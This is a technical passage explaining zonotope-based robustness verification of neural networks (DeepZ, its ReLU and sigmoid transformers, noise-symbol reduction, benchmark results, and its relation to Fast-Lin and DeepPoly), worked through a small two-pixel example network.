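The 16 pixels use the noise symbols ε₁ through ε₁₆. The next symbol, ε₁₇, represents the approximation error.

A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero adds little error. Over the range [−2, 2], μ is 0.5, but over [−0.1, 3.9], which is equally wide, it is about 0.05. As l approaches 0, λ approaches 1 and μ approaches 0, so the formula approaches the exact rule y = x. As u approaches 0, λ and μ both approach 0, so the formula approaches y = 0.

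The smallest parallelogram has area −ul, twice that of the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region containing the graph. A conference reviewer asked Singh and colleagues why they had not used the triangle. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle because it is not symmetric about a centre. Verifiers that use the triangle also typically have to solve linear programs, while the parallelogram needs only the formula above.

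That formula changes the expression of only one neuron. Singh and colleagues call such a transformer pointwise. Its running time is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and a computer can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel, whereas AI2 has to process them one after another.

For ReLU networks, three other methods from the same period, CAP, Fast-Lin and Neurify, form the strip with the same two lines as DeepZ. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) treat the four methods as equivalent here in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, and the reviewer had raised the same point. DeepZ differed from the others in its treatment of rounding errors and in the activation functions and network types it supported. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) still apply the rule in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, while following two perturbed inputs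 through a network at once.

### The two-pixel network with DeepZ

In the two-pixel network, both pixels range over [−1, 1], so x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. The first affine step gives x₃ = ε₁ + ε₂ and x₄ = ε₁ − ε₂, which both range over [−2, 2]. Both neurons are unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, so the ReLU step adds a new noise symbol for each, ε₃ for x₃ and ε₄ for x₄. The table shows the rest of the analysis beside the intervals from the first section.

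| Variable | DeepZ expression | DeepZ range | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375(ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅) | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
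| x₁₀ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄ + 0.5ε₆ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 2.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375(ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅) | [0.25, 4] | [1, 5] | [1, 3] |

The ε₂ terms cancel at x₇ because the zonotope encodes that brightening the second pixel raises x₅ and lowers x₆. This reduces the upper bound of x₇ from 4 to 3. The second ReLU layer then uses λ = 3/4 and μ = 3/8 for x₉, and λ = μ = 1/2 for x₁₀. Jovanović and colleagues work through the same network as far as x₈ and obtain the same ranges for x₇ and x₈.

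The last row proves the claim, because the difference between the scores is at least 0.25. The interval analysis had to merge the subtraction with the previous layer, but DeepZ does not, because the expression for x₁₁ contains every term of x₁₀, including the new symbol ε₆, and subtracting x₁₂ removes them all. The ranges of the two scores, [−0.25, 5.5] and [−1, 2], overlap, so they would not have been enough to prove the claim.

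But intervals gave the better lower bound, 1, which is also the true minimum. The parallelogram extends below zero on its left side, where y can be as low as λl, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. DeepZ therefore allows x₅, x₆ and x₇ each to be −1. It then treats the ReLU at x₇ as unstable and adds ε₅, although the interval analysis had already proved that x₇ is never negative.

As in AI2's worked example, the box is tighter in one respect and the zonotope in another, so computing both can help. In this network, combining them bounds x₇ to [0, 3]. The ReLU is then stable, x₉ also lies in [0, 3], and the difference between the scores lies in [1, 4], a tighter range than either analysis gives alone. But the verifier has to keep propagating the interval through to the output. If it used the interval only to show that the ReLU is stable and then continued with the zonotope alone,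 the lower bound on the difference would fall from 0.25 to 0 and the proof would fail.

Some later domains store more than a zonotope for this reason. DeepPoly, as Singh and colleagues describe it, keeps a numerical interval for every neuron alongside its linear bounds. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* uses constrained zonotopes, which add the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unstable neuron. In this example, the condition x₉ ≥ 0 alone would raise the lower bound on the difference to 1. With such conditions, though, the verifier can no longer compute a neuron's range from a sum of absolute values and has to solve linear programs instead.

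### What the least area guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that, among the sound approximations that change only the expression for y, their ReLU transformer has the smallest area in the plane of the neuron's input and output. The theorem does not cover the volume of the whole layer's zonotope. They note that minimising this volume would take too much computation and could not be done one neuron at a time. The theorem also does not guarantee the tightest possible bounds on the final scores.

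With λ = 0, the strip becomes the rectangle 0 ≤ y ≤ u, which is the interval rule for ReLU. Its area is u(u − l). For x₃ in the two-pixel network, which has the range [−2, 2], that area is 8, while DeepZ's parallelogram has area 4. Yet if the verifier used λ = 0 at both neurons of the first layer, x₇ would become 2 + ε₃ + ε₄, the second ReLU would be stable, and the lower bound on the difference would rise from 0.25 to 1. The best slope for a neuron depends on what later layers do with its output. If the result depends only on a lower bound on y, only the space below zero matters, so the rectangle's extra area above the graph does no harm.

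On most networks, the least-area slope nevertheless works much better than λ = 0. Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST without any defence, tried to certify the test images at 100 values of ε between 0 and 0.07, and measured the area under the curve of verified robustness. This area divided by 100 is roughly the average ε up to which an image could be certified, with ε capped at 0.07.

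| Method | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| Zonotope with λ = 0 at unstable neurons | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| DeepZ | 0.030 | 0.0025 |

The order was the same on all eight networks tested, including fully connected networks and networks trained on PGD attacks. With λ = 0, the method provably certifies every image that intervals can certify. This is not true of DeepZ, because intervals give the better bound on the two-pixel network.

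A verifier can also search for good slopes, since every λ between 0 and 1 gives a sound strip. Müller, Fischer and colleagues did this in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until its values settle. They start from the least-area slopes and, for images that are already close to being certified, adjust them by gradient descent. On an MNIST network with 87 neurons in that layer and ε = 0.05, this adjustment raised the number of certified images from 24 to 30 out of 100 and the average time per image from 7.8 to 17.5 seconds.

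### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth activation function such as sigmoid or tanh, which AI2 had no transformers for. Both functions are S-shaped. The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1.

Let f be one of these functions, and again take a strip of slope λ over the range [l, u]. DeepZ draws the lower line through the left end of the graph, (l, f(l)), and the upper line through the right end, (u, f(u)). The graph lies between these lines if the slope of f is at least λ everywhere on [l, u], because it then rises at least as fast as both lines. It starts on the lower line, so it never drops below it, and it ends on the upper line, so it can't have been above it earlier.

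The slope of an S-shaped function first increases and then decreases, so over any range it is smallest at one of the two ends. This means that λ can be at most the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u). The vertical distance between the lines is f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows, so the largest permitted slope gives the smallest area. The transformer is

y = λx + ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) + ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))·ε_new, with λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

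(In the last term, the published paper omits the brackets after the ½.)

On [−1, 1], the sigmoid rises from about 0.269 to about 0.731, and its slope is about 0.197 at both ends. DeepZ therefore bounds it with y ≈ 0.197x + 0.5 ± 0.034. For tanh on the same range, the slope at both ends is about 0.420, and the bound is y ≈ 0.420x ± 0.342.

These strips bound y by exactly [f(l), f(u)], the interval that box analysis would give for the same input range, because the lower line starts at f(l) and rises, and the upper line ends at f(u). The ReLU transformer does not have this property. Under the theorem for S-shaped functions, the strip has the least area only among strips with this exact output range.

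A strip can be much thinner if it is allowed to extend slightly beyond the function's range. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020), a framework for training robust networks, uses the slope of the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph. For the sigmoid on [−1, 1], that slope is about 0.231. The error falls from 0.034 to 0.007, but the output range widens from [0.269, 0.731] to [0.262, 0.738].

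Suppose two neurons receive the same x from [−1, 1] and a later layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is 0. Both transformers cancel the term in x, but each neuron's separate error symbol remains. The resulting bounds on the difference are ±0.069 for DeepZ and ±0.014 for the chord transformer, compared with ±0.462 for intervals.

The gap grows with the range of x. For the sigmoid on [−6, 6], the slope at the ends is only 0.0025, so DeepZ's strip is almost a rectangle and loses nearly all of the output's dependence on x. The chord has a slope of 0.083. More recent work on zonotopes also uses the chord, for example *From Points to Sets* (2026) for tanh.

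### Convolutions, max pooling and skip connections

Each noise symbol has a column in the matrix M, called its generator, which lists the symbol's weight in every neuron of the layer. In a convolutional network, the neurons of a layer form an image, or a stack of images with one per filter, and so do the entries of a generator. To apply the affine rule to a convolution, the verifier slides the filter across the centre and each generator, as though each were an image, and adds the bias only to the centre.

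In the 4×4 image example, the generator of ε₆ is an image with 0.1 in the second row and second column and zeros elsewhere. The 2×2 filter turns it into a 3×3 image whose first row starts with 0.2 and −0.1, with 0.1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. Each value is the weight of ε₆ in the corresponding output. Software that can run a convolution on a batch of images can therefore run it on a zonotope by treating the generators as the batch.

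The DeepZ paper gives no rule for max pooling, and none of its convolutional networks use it. *ERAN*, the verifier from ETH Zurich that now includes DeepZ, supports max pooling. A max pooling rule can be built from the rules above with the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Finding the largest of four values this way takes three ReLUs, each of which adds at most one noise symbol.

Residual networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's values past one or more layers and add them back in later. For example, a network might compute x − ReLU(x) for a neuron x in [−1, 1]. The true result lies in [−1, 0]. Interval analysis treats the two terms as independent and gives [−2, 1]. With x = ε₁, DeepZ writes the ReLU as 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The difference is −0.25 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂, which lies in [−1, 0.5]. Half of the uncertainty from x cancels because both terms share the noise symbol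 ε₁.

When the branches meet, the verifier has to match their symbols correctly. Ayers and colleagues add the two generator matrices column by column if both branches refer to the same symbols, and put the matrices side by side if they don't. A symbol created for one branch's ReLU errors must not share a column with one from the other branch. If it did, unrelated errors could cancel, and the verifier might certify a false property.

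Skip, the network that Singh and colleagues describe as residual, feeds the same image into two separate convolutional networks. It concatenates their outputs, 200 neurons from each, into one vector of 400 rather than adding them. The zonotope for this vector stacks the expressions from the two branches. Both sets of expressions use the same 784 pixel symbols, so the next layer can still cancel uncertainty that the branches share.

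### How the noise symbols accumulate

For an MNIST image, DeepZ starts with 784 noise symbols, one per pixel. Each unstable ReLU adds another, and ordinary layers don't remove any. With sigmoid or tanh, every neuron adds a symbol unless its input is a single fixed value.

DeepZ takes longer when more ReLUs are unstable, because each unstable ReLU adds a generator. In ConvSmall, the smallest convolutional network in the DeepZ paper, the first convolutional layer has 2,704 neurons on MNIST and the second has 800. The second convolution takes 204,800 multiplications in an ordinary run. DeepZ repeats this convolution for the centre and for each generator, or 785 times if every ReLU in the first layer is stable and 3,489 times if every one is unstable. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, so the analysis slows down as the perturbation set grows, whereas interval analysis needs two passes for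 any ε.

These counts assume that the program stores and multiplies every entry, although many entries are zero in the early layers. A new ReLU symbol starts with a weight in only one neuron, and after the second convolution of ConvSmall it affects at most 128 of the 800 outputs. A fully connected layer usually spreads every symbol to all of its neurons.

Memory use grows as well. The largest network in the paper, ConvSuper, has 38,560 ReLUs in its first two layers and 28,224 neurons in its third. If one in ten of those ReLUs is unstable, the third layer needs 4,640 generators with 28,224 entries each, or about 131 million weights. DeepZ stores each weight as a lower and an upper value to account for rounding error, so with 8-byte numbers these weights take about 2.1 gigabytes. If all the ReLUs were unstable, the third layer would need about 18 gigabytes.

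According to Müller and colleagues, analyzing a deep network with p neurons in each of its L layers takes time proportional to L²p³. Each layer can add p symbols, so layer k multiplies a p×p matrix by about kp generators, which takes about kp³ multiplications. The sum over all layers grows with L², so doubling the depth makes the analysis take about four times as long. If the number of symbols stayed around p, the time would be proportional to Lp³.

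### Merging noise symbols

To reduce the number of noise symbols, a verifier has to replace several symbols with fewer that cover at least as much. If it only deleted a symbol, the zonotope would shrink and might no longer contain every reachable value. The bluntest method is to convert the zonotope into a box, which removes all dependence between the neurons. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that a box always converts back into a zonotope with one new symbol per neuron. Albarghouthi describes a milder practice of occasionally projecting out some of the generators, chosen by a rule of thumb.

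*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) divides the main reduction methods into boxing and absorption. Boxing keeps the most useful generators and encloses the rest in a box. For each neuron, it adds up the absolute weights of the surplus symbols and uses the total as the weight of one new symbol. Absorption picks as many generators as there are neurons, expresses the surplus generators as combinations of them, and lengthens the chosen generators enough to cover the surplus.

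The neurons x₇ and x₈ of the two-pixel network have four generators: (1, 0) for ε₁, (0, 1) for ε₂, (0.5, 0.5) for ε₃ and (0.5, −0.5) for ε₄. Absorbing the last two into the first two doubles the lengths of those two and gives

x₇ = 1 + 2η₁ and x₈ = 2η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are new symbols. The separate ranges are still [−1, 3] and [−2, 2]. But x₇ + x₈, which could not exceed 4 before the reduction, can now reach 5.

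The new symbols also no longer stand for the pixels. If ε₁ is 1 and both ε₃ and ε₄ are −1, then x₇ is 1 and η₁ is 0, so η₁ differs from ε₁. If a later skip connection brings back the first pixel, written as ε₁, its terms cannot cancel against those in η₁. Goubault and Putot described the same loss for joins. A program that kept the name ε₁ for η₁ would be unsound.

The precision lost by boxing a generator depends on the next layer. If that layer has weight matrix W, a generator g adds |Wg| to the radii of the layer's neurons when it is kept and |W||g| when it is boxed. Krsmanović and colleagues define the loss as the difference between the two, summed over the neurons. In the two-pixel network, the generator of ε₁ at x₅ and x₆ is (0.5, 0.5), and the next layer computes the sum and the difference of these neurons. The generator adds 1 to the radius of x₇ and 0 to that of x₈ if it is kept,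 but 1 to both if it is boxed, so the loss is 1. The generator of ε₃ at the same point is (0.5, 0), and boxing it loses no precision in the next layer because it affects only one neuron.

RAZeR computes this quantity and a similar one for absorption, then uses the method with the lower value for each generator. In eleven simulations of dynamical systems, it gave tighter zonotopes than any single method in almost every case and took about 10% longer on average. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest also using it for neural network verification but did not test this. Their zonotopes had at least three times as many generators as dimensions, whereas the first layer of ConvSmall has 784 pixel symbols and 2,704 neurons. Boxing all the pixel symbols there would produce more symbols than it removed. Absorption requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per neuron, which is slow for layers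 of this size.

Hybrid zonotopes avoid the first of these problems by storing the boxed errors separately. As Ayers and colleagues define them, each neuron has a centre, its weights for the shared noise symbols, and a number b for an error it shares with no other neuron. The box part of a layer is a list of one number per neuron, not a matrix. At an unstable ReLU, the transformer multiplies the shared weights by λ and replaces b with λb + μ. An MNIST image keeps its 784 generators no matter how many neurons are unstable.

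The hybrid zonotope loses precision at the next affine layer. To keep the box part as a single list b, the verifier has to apply the interval rule, |W|b, so it no longer tracks that the same error affects several neurons. In the two-pixel network, this doesn't change the ranges of x₇ through x₁₀, but it does change the range of x₁₁, which adds x₉ and x₁₀. In the full zonotope, ε₄ has weight 0.375 in one and −0.25 in the other, so the two partly cancel. The hybrid zonotope adds their absolute values instead, which widens the range of x₁₁ from [−0.25, 5.5] to [−0.75, 6].

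A verifier can also move symbols between the two parts during the analysis. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) inserts decorrelation layers at chosen points. One version moves every shared symbol into the box part. Another keeps the k shared symbols with the largest total weight across the layer and moves the rest. Correlation layers turn box errors back into shared symbols so that the analysis can track them through later layers.

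Müller and colleagues combine both ideas for their networks that repeat one layer, where the number of symbols would otherwise grow with every repetition. They turn the box part into generators before each affine step, which keeps that step exact. At regular intervals, they merge all the generators into one per neuron, choosing the directions of the merged generators by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors extends furthest. On the 87-neuron network, the full method certified 30 of 100 images and took 17.5 seconds per image. Without the box part, it also certified 30 but took 23.2 seconds per image. With the box part alone, it took 0.4 seconds per image and certified none.

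## DeepZ: what it verified on convolutional networks

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. For each image and several values of ε, DeepZ had ten minutes to prove that no L∞ perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to about 25 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

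### The networks

The four purely convolutional architectures differ mainly in size. The table gives the paper's counts of hidden units for MNIST.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected hidden layers | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 16 and 32 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 100 | 3,604 |
| ConvMed | as ConvSmall, with padding | 1,000 | 4,804 |
| ConvBig | 32 of 3×3, 32 of 4×4 (stride 2), 64 of 3×3, 64 of 4×4 (stride 2), with padding | 512 and 512 | 34,688 |
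| ConvSuper | the same filters as ConvBig, stride 1, no padding | 512 and 512 | 88,500 |

A filter with stride 2 moves two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height of the image. Padding adds a border of zeros. The layer sizes actually add up to 5,704 units for ConvMed and 48,064 for ConvBig. The documentation of the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN), from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, lists these higher counts. The evaluation also includes Skip, the two-branch network described earlier, with 71,650 units.

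Because none of these networks uses max pooling, the results leave open how much precision DeepZ would lose on such layers.

Singh and colleagues compared networks trained in three ways. One group had no defence, another trained on images altered by a variant of PGD with 22 steps and two restarts, and the third used DiffAI, which trains a network on bounds from an abstract transformer instead of on individual attacks.

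### Results on networks trained with DiffAI

All the results for the largest networks are for versions trained with DiffAI. The table also includes two DeepZ results from Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly paper, for ConvSmall at 0.12 and CIFAR-10 ConvBig at 0.008.

| Dataset | Network | ε | Verified robustness | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.1 | 95% | at most 2 |
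| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.12 | 53% | at most 2 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| MNIST | Skip | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | 0.01 | 75% | at most 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 46 |

The DeepPoly paper, which repeats the ConvBig and ConvSuper figures, counts only images that the network classifies correctly. The share of all images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore lower. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports that a DiffAI-trained ConvBig classified 929 of the first 1,000 MNIST images correctly. If the network in the table was equally accurate, 97% corresponds to about 90 certified images out of the 100.

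The sample is also small. For 97 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. A reviewer of Singh and colleagues' first submission had objected to a sample of only ten images. The reviewer also noted that research on adversarial examples typically uses ε = 0.3 on MNIST. At that radius, DeepZ certified 37% of images on ConvBig.

The CIFAR-10 radii are much smaller. A change of 0.006 is about one and a half brightness levels. Singh and colleagues trained their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks using two PGD attacks, the stronger of which could change each pixel by 0.0313, or eight levels.

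DeepZ's verified robustness can also fall abruptly, as on ConvSmall, where it drops from 95% to 53% when ε rises from 0.1 to 0.12. DeepPoly certified 70% at ε = 0.12, so at least 17% of the images were robust but DeepZ's bounds were too loose to verify them.

### Networks trained without DiffAI

Another reviewer of Singh and colleagues' paper pointed out that networks trained to be verifiable are much easier to verify than others. The 97% result on ConvSuper is evidence that DeepZ can analyse a network with 88,500 hidden units within minutes, and that its bounds can stay tight through that many neurons if the training has favoured tight bounds. It is weak evidence about an ordinary network of the same size, because the paper has no results for ConvBig or ConvSuper without such training.

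Singh and colleagues trained ConvSmall in all three ways, which allows a direct comparison. On both datasets, the DiffAI version had the highest verified robustness and the undefended version had the lowest. On the undefended MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues tested, DeepZ could certify images only up to an average ε of about 0.03.

PGD training helps less reliably. A fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, trained against attacks with ε = 0.3, reached 95% verified robustness at ε = 0.04, the largest radius tested on it. On CIFAR-10, PGD training barely made the corresponding ReLU network easier to certify. PGD training teaches a network to classify the altered images that the attack finds, but it does not directly reward tight bounds on all the other images.

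An image that DeepZ fails to certify may still be robust. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a two-input network. DeepZ computes a lower bound of −0.45 on the difference between the scores, so it cannot prove the label, even though the true minimum is 1.25.

One reviewer therefore asked for attack results alongside the certificates. Successful attacks put an upper bound on the share of images that could be robust, and the gap between that bound and the verified share is the share still undecided. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab later published such a bound for a normally trained ConvSmall at ε = 0.12. The network classified 980 of the first 1,000 MNIST images correctly, and at most 746 of these were robust. PRIMA, a more precise verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly, proved 598 robust, leaving 148 undecided. The DeepZ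 paper doesn't report upper bounds on robustness, so its low percentages could reflect fragile networks, loose bounds computed by DeepZ, or both.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Singh and colleagues also tested ConvMed with smooth activation functions. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 82% of the properties on the sigmoid network and 33% on the tanh network. It took at most 22 seconds per image on average.

Part of this difference arises because DeepZ's strip is looser for tanh than for sigmoid. For inputs between −1 and 1, the error term is about 45% of the output's radius for tanh and about 15% for sigmoid. But the two networks' neurons may also have quite different input ranges, and the tanh network may be less robust. On a fully connected tanh network, DeepZ's imprecision was more clearly the cause, since DeepZ proved 1% of the properties at ε = 0.015 while DeepPoly proved 94%.

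### Running time

On ConvBig, DeepZ's average running time rises from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3, because a larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, which adds noise symbols. With sigmoid and tanh, the number of symbols barely depends on ε, so the running time hardly changes.

Larger layers also increase the running time. ConvSuper has less than twice as many neurons as ConvBig, but DeepZ took about 27 times as long on it at the same ε. ConvSuper's later layers stay large because its filters move one pixel at a time in every layer. An ordinary forward pass takes about 49 million multiplications, compared with 12 million for ConvBig, which accounts for a factor of four. Much of the rest probably comes from additional noise symbols, since ConvSuper's third and fourth layers contain 48,960 ReLUs and ConvBig's contain 15,680.

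CIFAR-10 images are slower to analyse than MNIST images partly because they start with more symbols. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, so it needs 3,072 symbols, compared with 784 for MNIST.

### Comparison with AI2 and Fast-Lin

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with two earlier verifiers on a single fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. They used six values of ε between 0.005 and 0.03 and ran the sequential version of DeepZ. AI2 was much slower than DeepZ and proved far fewer properties. This agrees with the analysis of AI2's meets and joins, but the paper doesn't measure DeepZ's advantage on a convolutional network.

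The other verifier was Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It proved the same share of properties as DeepZ at every ε, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Fast-Lin handled only fully connected ReLU networks, and its guarantees did not cover rounding errors.

A third competitor, a certifier by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, timed out in every run. According to a reviewer, Singh and colleagues ran only the variant that finds each neuron's range by optimisation. A variant that uses interval arithmetic for this step is probably much faster, so the timeouts are weak evidence about the method in general.

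### Why Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the same bounds

Fast-Lin bounds each neuron's value from above and below with two linear functions of the pixels, rather than storing a zonotope. It finds these functions by working backwards from the neuron to the input, replacing each ReLU along the way with a straight line. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that Fast-Lin then uses binary search to find the largest ε it can certify. For a fixed ε, its bounds are directly comparable with DeepZ's.

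Both methods enclose an unstable ReLU between the same parallel lines:

λx ≤ y ≤ λx + 2μ, with λ and μ as in DeepZ's ReLU transformer.

Suppose a later neuron contains the term wy. Fast-Lin bounds that neuron from above by using the upper line if w is positive and the lower line if w is negative. Both lines have slope λ, so the term in x is wλx either way. The constant is 2wμ if w is positive and 0 if w is negative.

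DeepZ writes the same term as

wy = wλx + wμ + wμ·ε_new.

The part after wλx has a maximum of wμ + |w|μ, which is also 2wμ when w is positive and 0 when w is negative. The lower bounds match in the same way.

The argument extends to deeper networks. The two methods compute the same ranges for the first affine layer, so they use the same λ and μ at the first ReLUs. Their ranges therefore also match at the next affine layer, and so on up to the scores.

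On the two-pixel network, Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the same bounds for x₇ and for the difference between the scores. DeepZ found that x₇ = x₅ + x₆ lies in [−1, 3]. Fast-Lin bounds x₅ above by 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₆ above by 0.5x₄ + 1. These sum to 0.5(x₃ + x₄) + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Its lower bounds, 0.5x₃ and 0.5x₄, sum to x₁, which is at least −1. At the output, Fast-Lin bounds x₉ below by 0.75x₇ and hence by 0.75x₁, so the difference between the scores, x₉ + 1, is at least 0.25.

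A third method, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, computes the same bounds. It replaces the network with a linear program and computes bounds from the dual, a related problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound on the original. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope at any layer has exactly Wong and Kolter's bounds.

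Findings about one of these methods therefore often apply to the others. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method can obtain by relaxing each ReLU separately. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds certified only slightly larger radii than Wong and Kolter's method, while PGD attacks succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger. DeepZ's bounds are the same as Wong and Kolter's, so a better relaxation of individual ReLUs would close little of this gap. A slightly larger certified radius can still change the verdict on many images at a fixed ε, as DeepPoly's 70% on ConvSmall illustrates.

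DeepZ at first supported more kinds of network than linear-bound methods did, but *CNN-Cert* (2018) soon extended linear bounds to convolutional, max pooling and residual layers, and ran up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin. Backward substitution also works when the lines above and below a ReLU have different slopes, which a zonotope with one new noise symbol per ReLU cannot represent.

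## DeepPoly: linear bounds traced back to the input

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines that can have different slopes. It records how each neuron depends on the neurons just before it, rather than carrying a zonotope forward through the network. To compute a neuron's range, it traces these dependences back to the pixels.

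### Two linear bounds and an interval

DeepPoly treats a network as a numbered list of variables, like x₁ to x₁₂ in the two-pixel network. For every variable it stores:

- a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, each a constant plus a weighted sum of variables with smaller numbers;
- an interval [l, u] that contains every value the linear bounds allow.

For an affine step, both linear bounds are the affine expression itself, so DeepPoly loses no precision there. For example, x₅ + x₆ is both the lower and upper bound of x₇.

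Together, the linear bounds describe a convex polyhedron. General polyhedra were too slow for AI2, partly because the number of constraints can grow exponentially during the analysis. DeepPoly avoids this growth by allowing only two linear constraints per variable.

### The ReLU rule

DeepPoly treats stable ReLUs exactly. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, it uses the same upper line as DeepZ, which passes through both ends of the graph:

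y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The lines y = 0 and y = x both lie below the graph. The smallest convex region around the graph uses both, but DeepPoly keeps only one. If a later neuron added up p ReLU outputs with two lower bounds each, there would be 2ᵖ ways to combine them, or four for x₇ in the two-pixel network.

DeepPoly chooses the line that leaves the smaller area:

- With y ≥ 0, the region is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), and its area is ½u(u − l). DeepPoly uses it if u ≤ |l|.
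- With y ≥ x, the region is a triangle with corners (l, l), (l, 0) and (u, u), and its area is ½|l|(u − l). DeepPoly uses it if u > |l|.

In the second case, DeepPoly stores the interval [l, u] for y, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The linear bounds alone allow y to be as low as l, and the stored interval has to contain every value they allow.

### Back-substitution

To find an upper bound for a variable, DeepPoly starts with its linear upper bound and replaces each variable in it with a bound in terms of earlier variables. The sign of the coefficient determines which bound it inserts. If the coefficient is positive, the expression is largest when the variable is large, so DeepPoly inserts the variable's upper bound. If the coefficient is negative, the expression is largest when the variable is small, so DeepPoly inserts the lower bound. An expression v + Σ wⱼxⱼ therefore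 becomes

v + Σ ( max(wⱼ, 0) · upperⱼ + min(wⱼ, 0) · lowerⱼ ).

DeepPoly then collects the terms, which may cancel, and repeats the step until only pixels remain. Finally, it replaces each pixel with its largest value if its coefficient is positive and its smallest value if its coefficient is negative. No step can make the expression smaller, so the result is a valid upper bound. For a lower bound, DeepPoly swaps the rules for positive and negative coefficients.

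In the two-pixel network, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2]. The two candidate areas are equal, and DeepPoly then takes y ≥ 0. This gives

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

Both coefficients in x₇ = x₅ + x₆ are positive, so DeepPoly substitutes the upper lines of x₅ and x₆ to get the upper bound. These lines are the same as Fast-Lin's and again give x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, whereas Fast-Lin's is −1.

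Because x₆ has a negative coefficient in x₈ = x₅ − x₆, the upper bound of x₈ combines the upper bound of x₅ with the lower bound of x₆. This gives 0.5x₃ + 1 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which is at most 2. The table lists the results next to DeepZ's.

| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | DeepPoly range | DeepZ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 0 | 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x₆ | 0 | 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
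| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | x₇ | x₇ | [0, 3] | [−0.75, 3] |
| x₁₀ | 0 | 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | [1, 5.5] | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
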